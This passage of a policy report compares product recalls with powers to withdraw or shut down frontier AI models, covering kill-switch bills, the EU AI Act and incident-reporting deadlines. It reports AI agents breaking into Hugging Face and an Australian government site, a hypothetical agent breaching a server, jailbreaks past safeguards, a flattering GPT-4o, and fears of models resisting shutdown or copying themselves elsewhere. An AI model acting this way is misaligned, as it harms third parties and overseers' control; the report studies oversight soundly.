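| Most food | Within 24 hours of finding a reasonable probability of serious harm | Yes, if the company won't act voluntarily |
| Medical devices | Within 10 working days of starting a recall to reduce a health risk | Yes, if serious harm or death is reasonably likely |
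| Most medicines | Within three working days of learning of certain quality problems | No, except for controlled substances such as opioids |

The FDA issued its first mandatory food recall order in 2018, seven years after it gained the power to do so. Triangle Pharmanaturals had refused to recall herbal products contaminated with salmonella.

A company that sells an unsafe medicine can delay a recall more easily, because the FDA cannot order one. In October 2023, FDA inspectors found unsanitary conditions at an Indian factory that made eye drops for American pharmacy chains. The FDA recommended a recall on 25 October and warned the public two days later, but the manufacturer did not announce one until mid-November. The agency can also ask a court to let it seize a medicine, or withdraw the medicine's approval. The FDA still gets most companies to recall dangerous medicines, probably because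 few want to keep selling a product that the government has publicly called unsafe.

### Peloton and the meaning of "voluntary"

A company that agrees to a recall can influence the remedy and the wording of the announcement, and it avoids a public hearing about its product. The regulator gets the product out of people's homes in weeks instead of years. Its power to order a recall affects the terms of the agreement even when it never uses that power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a similar influence over the nuclear operators' institute.

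Peloton, which makes exercise equipment, at first refused to settle. Starting in December 2018, it received reports that its Tread+ treadmill was pulling people, pets and objects under the back of the machine. By the time the company reported the problem to the CPSC, it knew of more than 150 such incidents, including the death of a child and 13 injuries.

On 17 April 2021 the CPSC issued its own public warning, telling people with small children or pets to stop using Peloton's treadmill. Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and said customers could use the treadmill safely if they followed the instructions. On 5 May it gave in and offered full refunds for about 125,000 machines. Its chief executive, John Foley, apologised for not having cooperated sooner. The recall was officially voluntary, but Peloton agreed to it only after the government had warned the public and journalists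 had covered the danger for more than two weeks.

In January 2023, Peloton agreed to pay a civil penalty of $19,065,000 for reporting the hazard late and for distributing 38 of the treadmills after the recall. The company had estimated that the recall would reduce its revenue by $165 million in a single quarter, more than eight times the penalty. Under the earlier deterrence formula, a company considering only these two figures would have had a financial reason to delay the recall as long as possible. Lawsuits and brand damage add to the cost of waiting, but they also depend on someone finding out.

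### How many products get repaired

The average passenger vehicle recall reaches 75% of the affected vehicles, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group. The rate is 83% for newer vehicles, 44% for those five to 10 years old, and lower still for older ones. Older cars have often been resold, so the manufacturer may not have the owner's address, and the owner is less likely to take the car to a dealer.

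For household products, the CPSC estimated in 2017 that companies corrected about 65% of recalled items overall but only 6% of those already in consumers' hands. Most of the corrected items were still in warehouses and shops.

Manufacturers can find most car owners through government registration records, and a car is valuable enough for its owner to spend a morning getting it repaired. Toasters have no such register. A buyer who hears about a toaster recall may decide that a $20 refund isn't worth the trouble, or may throw the toaster away. Companies can't count products that people have discarded or stopped using, so the 6% figure overstates the remaining danger. But even if half of the owners had already thrown the product away, almost nine in ten of the rest would still have an uncorrected one.

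### Whether recalls prevent accidents

The main study of how vehicle recalls affect accidents is Bae and Benítez-Silva's *Do vehicle recalls reduce the number of accidents?* (2011). Their accident data covered a different sample of drivers each year, so they could not follow the same people over time. Instead they grouped drivers by car model and followed each group, a method known as a synthetic panel. They then compared each model's accidents with its recall data.

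In one study of car recalls, a 10% increase in a car model's recall rate reduced its accidents by an estimated 0.78% to 1.6%. For a model with 1,000 accidents a year, that would mean about 8 to 16 fewer. The effect was larger for recalls classified as hazardous and for accidents that injured someone, and much smaller for accidents that only damaged property. Models with a larger share of recalled cars repaired also had fewer accidents in the following years. These results are what we would expect if the repairs were preventing accidents.

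However, the size of the effect is hard to believe. McDonald (2009), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that vehicle faults do not contribute to the overwhelming majority of crashes, and NHTSA's own research attributes the critical failure to the vehicle in only about 2% of cases. If so, a 10% increase in recalls could hardly prevent as many as 1.6% of all accidents by repairing defects alone. News of a recall may also make owners drive less or more carefully. Selection bias may explain part of the effect too, since owners who respond to recall letters are probably more cautious than those who ignore them.

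The estimate also depends on how the researchers did the analysis. *Do Vehicle Recalls Reduce the Number of Accidents?* (Benitez-Silva and Bae, 2005), an earlier working-paper version of the same study, put the reduction at around 2%. A follow-up by the same researchers, *The effects of automobile recalls on the severity of accidents*, found that injuries became less severe after a recall of a new model. The direction of the effect is therefore plausible and fairly consistent, but the exact figures deserve little confidence.

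McDonald also objects to the cost of recalls. He puts carmakers' total warranty spending, which covers recalls and other repairs, at well over $12 billion a year. The cost is a reason to focus recalls on the most dangerous defects, where Bae and Benítez-Silva found the largest benefit.

### Whether the cost makes companies more careful or more secretive

Recalls may also prevent harm by making companies design safer products. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985) that shareholders of drug companies and carmakers lost considerably more from a recall than the direct cost of carrying it out. Later researchers disputed the result for cars. There is some evidence that a carmaker's vehicles have fewer accidents and recalls in the years after a large recall, partly because its later models are more reliable.

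An expensive recall gives engineers a reason to prevent defects, but it also gives managers a reason to keep quiet about the ones that slip through. The company bears most of the cost when it announces the recall, and a defect that nobody hears about may cost it very little. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022), who compiled data on how long carmakers take to recall a defective vehicle, note that bad publicity and lost sales can make companies reluctant to act.

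Companies also seem to wait for one another before announcing recalls. In *Hiding in the Herd* (2022), Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues studied nearly five decades of recalls by six large carmakers and found that about three-quarters came in clusters. The share price of the company that went first fell up to two-thirds more than those of the companies that followed. Shared suppliers could explain some of the clusters, because a faulty part may affect several brands at once, but the larger fall still gives every company a reason not to go first.

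A deadline for reporting defects, with penalties for missing it, is meant to counter this temptation. Making recalls cheaper would also help, because a company that can repair its products with a software update has much less to lose by admitting a defect. But it may also be tempted to choose an easy fix over an effective one.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars, covering every model it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. The system keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver has to pay attention and be ready to take over. NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot for more than two years and had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but agreed to a recall to resolve the investigation.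 In its filing, Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

Tesla sent the remedy to the cars as a software update with five main changes:

1. Drivers could choose to switch on Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two. With this setting, turning the wheel by accident shuts off the cruise control as well as the steering, so the car slows down and the driver notices.
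2. The car checked the driver's attention more strictly when it approached traffic lights or stop signs away from motorways.
3. It monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
4. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week.
5. On two models, warnings appeared in larger type and higher on the screen.

About 90% of the cars had the update by the end of March 2024. By the end of 2025, 98.8% had it, leaving fewer than 24,000 without it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) shows that a later Tesla software recall, for a fault in detecting an unlatched bonnet, had reached 99.3% of cars by mid-2026. Recalls that require a visit to a dealer rarely have completion rates close to these.

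NHTSA nevertheless opened an investigation into the remedy on 25 April 2024, less than five months after Tesla filed the recall. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, though it lists no injuries. The agency's test drivers had also covered the driver-facing camera and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

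NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), gives the details. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it on or off even while driving. It was meant to prevent confusion when a driver accidentally cancels the automatic steering but the cruise control stays on. Five of the 20 crashes were of this kind, and another six involved a loss of control on slippery roads. Tesla had released a separate update to reduce crashes caused by skidding on water, and NHTSA asked why the recall did not include it.

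Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy". The evidence in the letter supports him on the optional setting, which did nothing for drivers who did not find it in the menu, but it does not establish that the update as a whole failed. If drivers had used Autopilot for a billion miles since the update, for instance, 20 crashes would amount to one every 50 million miles, which would be an improvement only if crashes had been more frequent before it. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the miles driven with Autopilot before and after the update.

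The speed of the update made the comparison harder. Researchers can compare repaired cars with similar unrepaired ones when a repair takes years to reach everyone, but few unrepaired cars remain when nine in ten are updated within four months. The crash rate may also have changed for other reasons, such as the weather or Tesla's other updates. A company could keep a comparison group by updating randomly chosen cars a few weeks before the rest, but only if the danger was small enough to justify the delay.

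A recall's benefit depends on how many products get the remedy and how much of the danger the remedy removes. If a new part eliminates a fault and reaches 75% of cars, it prevents about 75% of the accidents the fault would have caused. A software update that reaches 98.8% of cars but stops only a fifth of the accidents in those cars prevents about 20%. To match the new part, the update would have to stop 76% of the accidents in the cars it reaches. Completion rates were a reasonable measure when the main difficulty was getting owners to visit a dealer, but they are much less informative when the manufacturer can install the remedy remotely. The same will be true when an AI developer replaces a faulty model on its own servers.

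Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, filed a recall because its cars sometimes passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. In Austin, one drove on while a pupil was crossing the street. RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo had finished updating all 2,895 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, before it filed the recall on 10 December. Most of the incidents known to NHTSA took place after the update, so in November 2026 the agency opened an investigation into whether the fix was adequate. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

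Remote repairs can also satisfy the regulator. In early 2025, Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars that could lose their power steering, and fixed them with a software update. NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026 (Quartz, 2026). Engineers could check directly whether the new software protected the car's electronics, where the fault was, whereas the Autopilot update had to address drivers' inattention and could only be judged by how they behaved on the road.

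## Withdrawing or shutting down a frontier AI model

An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can disable it for every user within hours, without tracing any owners. OpenAI took about a day to replace a faulty version of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, and Anthropic cut off two models on the evening it received a government order in June 2026. It is much harder to shut down a model that other businesses depend on, and nobody can fully recall one whose weights the developer has published. The European Union can legally require developers to withdraw models. In the United States, several proposals would create a similar power, and the government has used export controls in the meantime.

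### What a recall can mean for a model

When a developer withdraws a hosted AI model, nobody outside the company can use it, because customers send requests to the developer's servers and never have a copy. By contrast, people who already own a withdrawn product such as a toaster can keep using it. The developer can also take milder or more drastic steps.

| Measure | What the developer has to do | Where it fails |
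|---|---|---|
| Block a capability | Train the model to refuse, or add a filter that checks requests and answers | Some users get around the block, and it also stops harmless requests |
| Restrict users | Verify who users are and close some accounts | People use false identities or other people's accounts |
| Roll back | Keep an earlier version in working order, with enough servers to run it | The earlier version has its own faults, and customers may need the newer features |
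| Withdraw | Close all access, including through cloud companies that resell the model | Services that depend on the model stop working |
| Stop internal use | End staff access, automated agents and any training that uses the model | Outsiders can't easily see whether the company has complied |
| Delete the weights | Erase every copy, including backups | Stolen or published copies survive, and investigators lose evidence |

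To block a capability, a developer often adds a classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. Suppose 1 in 5,000 requests is dangerous, and the classifier stops 99% of those but also 0.5% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would stop 198 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, or 25 harmless requests for each dangerous one. If the developer makes the classifier less strict to satisfy customers, more dangerous requests will get through.

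Users also find "jailbreaks", ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it suspects no developer can currently prevent them all. It tries to ensure that each jailbreak either unlocks very little or is very hard to find. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to detect and stop successful attacks.

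Withdrawal does the most damage to customers who have built the model into their own products. A company that sells note-taking software to hospitals, for instance, may send every recording to one developer's model. If the developer withdraws that model without notice, the company can switch to another, but the new model will respond differently to the same instructions, and someone has to check that it doesn't get drug doses wrong. Advance notice would help the hospitals, but it would also prolong the danger.

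A model used only inside the company that developed it was never on the market, so ordinary recall law doesn't apply to it. It can still do harm, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. To stop internal use, a company has to cut off its employees' access and shut down its automated agents, which may be running on thousands of machines. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reports that California's advisers want independent organisations to test shutdown procedures regularly, to make sure that a model can't resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

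Investigators may need the model to find out what went wrong, which is a reason not to delete its weights. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill discussed below, would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the weights and the records of the model's operation. Storing the weights offline gives most of the protection of deleting them, as long as nobody steals them.

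### Why nobody can recall published weights

Even if a published model is taken down from every hosting site, people can still use the copies they have downloaded. Unlike Tesla, which repaired Autopilot remotely, the developer can't repair those copies, because anyone who prefers the old version can keep it. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals.

Smaller open-weight models don't need a data centre. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, wrote in November about running one, Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop. The largest need several expensive processors, so many people use them through hosting companies. Ordering the main hosts to stop offering a model would cut off most casual users. It would do much less to stop a government or a well-funded criminal group, which could run the model on its own hardware and is also more capable of using it for something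 catastrophic.

The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to companies that offer a model through a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". The bill might therefore not cover a developer that only published weights, but it could cover a cloud company that hosted them if the company earned enough from the model. California's advisers concede that disabling models already running on independent servers would be difficult, according to Al Bayan.

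The best remaining safeguard is to check a model before publishing its weights. A developer could offer a new model only through its own servers for six months, then publish the weights if no serious problem appeared. This would delay researchers and start-ups that rely on open weights, and it would miss dangers that emerge only after users retrain the model. But the developer could still reverse a mistake during those six months.

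### OpenAI's rollback and removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users excessively and, according to the company, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night as a stopgap and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

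OpenAI acted quickly once it recognised the problem, but some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, and none of the tests that could block a release specifically checked for flattery. The fault was unusually easy to spot, since users saw it in ordinary conversations and posted examples online. If the update had helped one user in a million to make a weapon, the company might not have noticed for months.

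OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu for product rather than safety reasons on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the model and others because they had come to treat it as a friend. Within about a day, Altman said paying customers could have it back, and he later called the sudden removal a mistake.

The protests show that withdrawing a model can hurt people even when a newer one replaces it immediately, but they are a poor guide to how many people it hurts. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though by then only paying customers could select it. Some users' attachment to GPT-4o may also have been part of the danger. Lawsuits filed in 2025 allege that the model's agreeable manner contributed to users' suicides. A regulator that withdrew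 such a model for safety reasons might therefore face protests from some of the people it was trying to protect.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government came close to ordering a recall of a frontier model on 12 June 2026, when it directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

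Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Its other models remained available.

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the department used national security export controls. These rules restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. They can also treat giving a foreigner access to it inside the United States as an export, so such an order can apply to a company's own staff. Anthropic said the government had cited "national security authorities", but its statement did not name a statute or regulation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls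 on frontier AI.

Export-control law was a poor substitute for a safety recall. The government did not have to show that the models were too dangerous for Americans to use, and it did not order Anthropic to stop Americans from using them. If the company had been able to check users' nationality and cut off only foreigners, such as a Canadian hospital, American criminals could have kept using both models.

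Accounts of the reason for the order differ. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) says it reportedly came after Amazon told the administration about a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, which raised fears that China could use the model. Anthropic says Amazon's researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5. The company reviewed a demonstration and says the technique revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. It also says the letter did not explain the government's concern in detail, which made the order hard to assess or contest.

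Willison quotes Anthropic's announcement on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, customers began to regain access on 1 July. The controls had lasted 18 days. Customers could use Anthropic's older models in the meantime, so the disruption was milder than a withdrawal of everything the company sold. The order evidently didn't ruin Anthropic, which listed on the stock market that November.

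Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in statute, with clear rules and a basis in technical facts. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify "recalling a commercial model", hardly any developer could release a new one. The argument is strong if Anthropic's technical account is correct, because every developer's safeguards have weaknesses of this kind. It would be much weaker if the jailbreak had unlocked abilities that no other public model had.

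### Four powers to stop a model

Lawmakers and companies have since proposed dedicated powers, which the press usually calls "kill switches". In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that it remains dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The European law and the three American proposals differ greatly on these questions.

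| | EU AI Act, Article 93 | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft bill | California's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Introduced on 23 July 2026; still in committee in late August | Private draft, leaked in October 2026 | Released on 18 November 2026; needs legislation |
| Trigger | A measure is "necessary and appropriate" | A defined incident, such as resistance to shutdown, loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control, if the company does not contain it |
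| Who decides | European Commission | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | State officials |
| Standard of proof | "Serious and substantiated concern" for risk-reduction measures; none specified for withdrawal | None specified; the Secretary must determine that an incident has occurred | Detailed proof of the danger, and that no milder measure would work | Compelling evidence |
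| Duration | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | 45 days, renewable with fresh proof | Until the danger has passed |
| Appeal | EU courts | Reconsideration by the Secretary, then a federal appeals court; the request for reconsideration does not suspend the order | The judge hears the case before making an order | A court can review the order after it takes effect, and may suspend it |
| Internal models | Mostly not, before release | Probably not, if the company never offers the model to others | Yes | Apparently yes |

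Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although the measure is worded as a request, a company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may first hold talks with the developer, and the Commission can make any resulting commitments legally binding. The company normally has at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission acts, unless the matter is too urgent. The procedure suits a persistent fault better than an emergency that develops within days. The Act also largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market.

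The AI Kill Switch Act has a faster procedure, but it starts strangely late. The U.S. House bill, H.R. 9917, is by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would cover models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to shut their models down, and Homeland Security could order them to do so once it determined that an incident "has occurred". The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might only require a company to suspend some accounts.

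The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face attack that prompted much of the interest in the bill, Anadolu Agency points out. But outside testing, the bill defines loss of control as any case in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could include a coding agent deleting the wrong folder. Homeland Security would have to decide which of these failures were serious enough for an order.

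A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. One with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so if the model brought in most of its income, paying the fine might be cheaper than shutting the model down. The government could also go to court to enforce the order. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed the bill as still in committee at the end of August. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

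Anthropic's draft bill takes the opposite approach: a judge would hear the case before a model is halted. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says Politico reported on 16 October that the company had been showing the bill to members of Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that the Commerce Department could not halt a model itself, even after finding an imminent risk. No other federal agency could suspend one either.

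Critics thought the draft would make a dangerous model too hard to stop. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, objected that the judge would give the department's expert view no special weight, and that the government would have to prove its whole case again every 45 days. He doubted that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would clearly count as "present or impending" under the draft. The draft also seemed meant to stop states from halting models themselves. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court, so that the public would not depend on one official's willingness to act.

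The blogger thezvi collected other reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, complained that the court would have to consider the harm a suspension might do to the developer but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said the draft closely followed Anthropic's framework from June and ignored everything that had happened since.

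Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns. He also thought limiting the shutdown power could make sense for someone who didn't trust the president to use it responsibly. Anthropic had particular reason for distrust, since the administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June.

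According to CNA, Anthropic replied that the draft would write its June framework into law and let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". Wiblin says Amodei admitted that the company could have handled the matter better, but blamed poor communication. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws, but Wiblin says the changes still would not let states halt training or deployment.

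Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the text as an early draft, so these terms may change. Amodei's November essay set a much lower threshold, unacceptable risk instead of imminent catastrophe, and a new draft would show whether the company is committed to it.

Of the American proposals, California's is the quickest to take effect. Governor Newsom released it on 18 November, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that an order would bind the company immediately, although a judge could suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate what went wrong.

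The company would have the first chance to contain the problem. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state's power would apply when a company refused to act, and Al Bayan adds that it would also apply when a company tried and failed. Developers would have to work with the cloud companies that host their models to plan how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access.

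None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with it on "real shutdown authority". In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down completely, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

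### A dangerous answer to one request in 10,000

Suppose researchers find that a deployed model will explain how to make a virus more contagious in 1 of every 10,000 requests for such help, and refuses the other 9,999. The rate sounds low, but users can ask again. If each attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one dangerous answer in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

Someone who asks 100 times has about a 1% chance of success, and a program that asks 7,000 times has about a 50% chance. The developer would probably notice 7,000 requests about viruses from one account, but might miss them if they came from several hundred accounts.

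To confirm a repair, testers would also need about 30,000 requests without a dangerous answer. That would make them 95% confident that the true rate of such answers was below 1 in 10,000.

The European Commission could probably act on the researchers' evidence. It would most likely first ask the developer to add a filter, and it could seek the model's withdrawal if the filter failed.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would struggle to justify an order because nobody has died and the model is not resisting its operators. The government might argue that control had been lost because the model disobeyed its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context", which the bill mentions. But it would have to show that the model was pursuing an unintended goal, and examples from structured testing wouldn't count. It might have to wait until someone had used the model's answers to kill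 at least 10 people.

Under Anthropic's draft, a biological weapon is one of the listed dangers, and a contagious virus could easily kill more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent. A failure rate would probably not persuade the judge without evidence that someone capable of making the virus was trying to get help. The judge would also ask why a filter wouldn't be enough.

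California would also have difficulty showing that the danger was imminent, but its officials could act before a hearing. The state would have no reason to intervene if the developer blocked all detailed questions about viruses on the day it learned of the flaw, but its case would be much stronger if the developer refused to do so or kept releasing filters that didn't work.

A filter is the sensible first response in all these cases, because it removes most of the danger while barely affecting people who use the model for something else. If the developer had published the weights, though, none of the four powers could retrieve the copies already downloaded.

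### Weighing a wrongful shutdown against delay

A wrongful shutdown harms the developer and its customers for as long as it lasts, while delay leaves the public exposed to whatever the model might do. If a suspension would remove the danger completely, and officials consider only the average cost, they should order one when

q × H > C

where q is the probability that the flaw causes a catastrophe on a given day, H is the cost of that catastrophe, and C is the daily cost of the suspension. Suppose the suspension would cost $20 million a day. For a catastrophe that would cost $1 billion, it would be worthwhile only if the daily probability were above 2%. For one that would cost $1 trillion, such as a severe epidemic, a daily probability of 1 in 50,000 would be enough.

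Requiring harm to be imminent is therefore reasonable for moderate disasters but too strict for the worst ones. Wiblin's 10% chance of extinction within a year is about 0.03% a day. That risk would easily justify suspending a model, but a judge might not consider the danger imminent.

An official could use the formula to justify almost any shutdown by imagining a large enough disaster, because nobody can accurately measure q for an event that has never happened. Requiring evidence of how the model would cause the harm and requiring officials to try milder measures first both limit this abuse. If a filter costs $1 million a day and removes 90% of the risk of the $1 trillion epidemic, a full suspension would cost another $19 million a day to remove the remaining 10%. That would be justified only if the daily probability without the filter were at least about 1 in 5,300, nearly ten times the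 earlier threshold.

A company can restore a suspended model, as Anthropic did in July, but nobody can undo an epidemic, which is a good reason to let an order take effect before a full hearing. Acting before a hearing makes a quick review essential. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and the AI Kill Switch Act sets no limit on how long an order can last. If the Secretary didn't answer a company's request for reconsideration within five days, the bill would treat the request as refused. The company could then go to the appeals court, but the bill gives the court no deadline. Nothing establishes that the June order was retaliation against Anthropic, but an administration that wanted to punish a company could do so effectively with an order of unlimited length.

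The better rule would be an order that takes effect immediately but expires within a week or two unless a judge extends it. California's recommendation is closest to this, although it has no fixed expiry date. Anthropic's draft has an expiry date, but requires the government to prove its case before the first order, when delay could be most dangerous.

Customers would also need protection if a model suddenly became unavailable. The AI Kill Switch Act would have Homeland Security consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether services could move to a backup or an earlier model. A hospital could then keep using its note-taking software while the developer repaired the new model.

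The case for ordering a quick shutdown is strongest when only the developer uses the model, because a mistaken order would mainly delay the company's research and would not interrupt services at places like hospitals. Outsiders are least likely to notice a danger in such a model, so officials would usually have to learn of it from the company or its employees.

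## Deadlines for reporting and responding to incidents

California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours from January 2027. These deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident, so they can't speed up discovery. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, the company took up to eight weeks to notice and at least four more weeks to tell the government. The state laws probably wouldn't have required a report, because the break-in injured nobody.

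### The stages of an incident

Suppose a developer is testing a coding agent, and the agent breaks into a parcel company's server. The incident might unfold like this:

1. Event, 1 March: the agent gets into the server.
2. Detection, 10 April: an engineer reviewing old test logs notices the break-in.
3. Containment, 10 April: the developer halts the agent and all similar tests.
4. First report, 13 April: the developer tells the parcel company and the regulator.
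5. Updates, from 20 April: the developer adds details, such as which files the agent opened.
6. Root-cause report, 25 May: the developer explains that a configuration mistake had let the agent reach the internet.
7. Repair, 1 June: the developer finishes rebuilding its test system so that the mistake can't recur.

The developer has met a 72-hour deadline, but the parcel company heard about the break-in 43 days after it happened because the developer took 40 days to discover it. A 24-hour deadline would have shortened the delay by two days, and monitoring that caught the agent within a day would have shortened it by 39.

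OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, the monitoring allowed OpenAI to alert New South Wales to a new hack within 48 hours.

A deadline that starts at discovery can also discourage a company from reviewing its old logs, since it has to report only what it finds. American health-privacy rules address this by treating a breach as discovered on the first day that the organisation would have known about it through reasonable diligence. If a hospital ignores its own alarms, that time still counts towards the deadline.

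New York's RAISE Act gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which leaves a company more room to argue that it had found something odd but had not yet concluded that it was a critical safety incident. Neither law specifies how hard a developer must search for incidents, although a large developer's framework must explain how it identifies them.

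OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles possible safety incidents. Alerts can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then judge whether the event is a safety incident and how severe it is, investigate the cause, and analyse whether any law requires the company to report it. The framework commits the company to meeting legal deadlines but sets no time limit for that analysis, and under California's wording a slow analysis could delay the start of the reporting period.

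### Reporting deadlines in other fields

Data protection, cybersecurity, securities and road-safety law all have reporting deadlines, and they start at different moments.

| Rule | What a company must report | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of it | Missing details can follow in stages |
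| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | A significant incident at an organisation such as a power company or hospital | A warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 | A final report a month after the fuller notice |
| US securities rule | A cyber incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it matters | An amendment with any missing facts |
| US order on automated vehicles | Certain crashes | One day for serious crashes at first; five days since June 2025 | Updates as the company learns more |

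The securities rule's four-day deadline starts the latest, because it runs from when a listed company decides that an incident matters to investors. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay" but can study the incident for some time first. Some companies reported incidents before they had decided, and in 2024 an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked them to disclose such incidents under a different heading, so that investors would not mistake them for important ones.

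The best-known case of a quick but incomplete report came under the automated-vehicle rule. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, but its first reports left out the dragging. California's vehicle regulator said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report.

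A regulator can easily check whether a report arrived on time, but it needs another source to confirm that the report is complete, such as video, a witness or records it has the power to demand.

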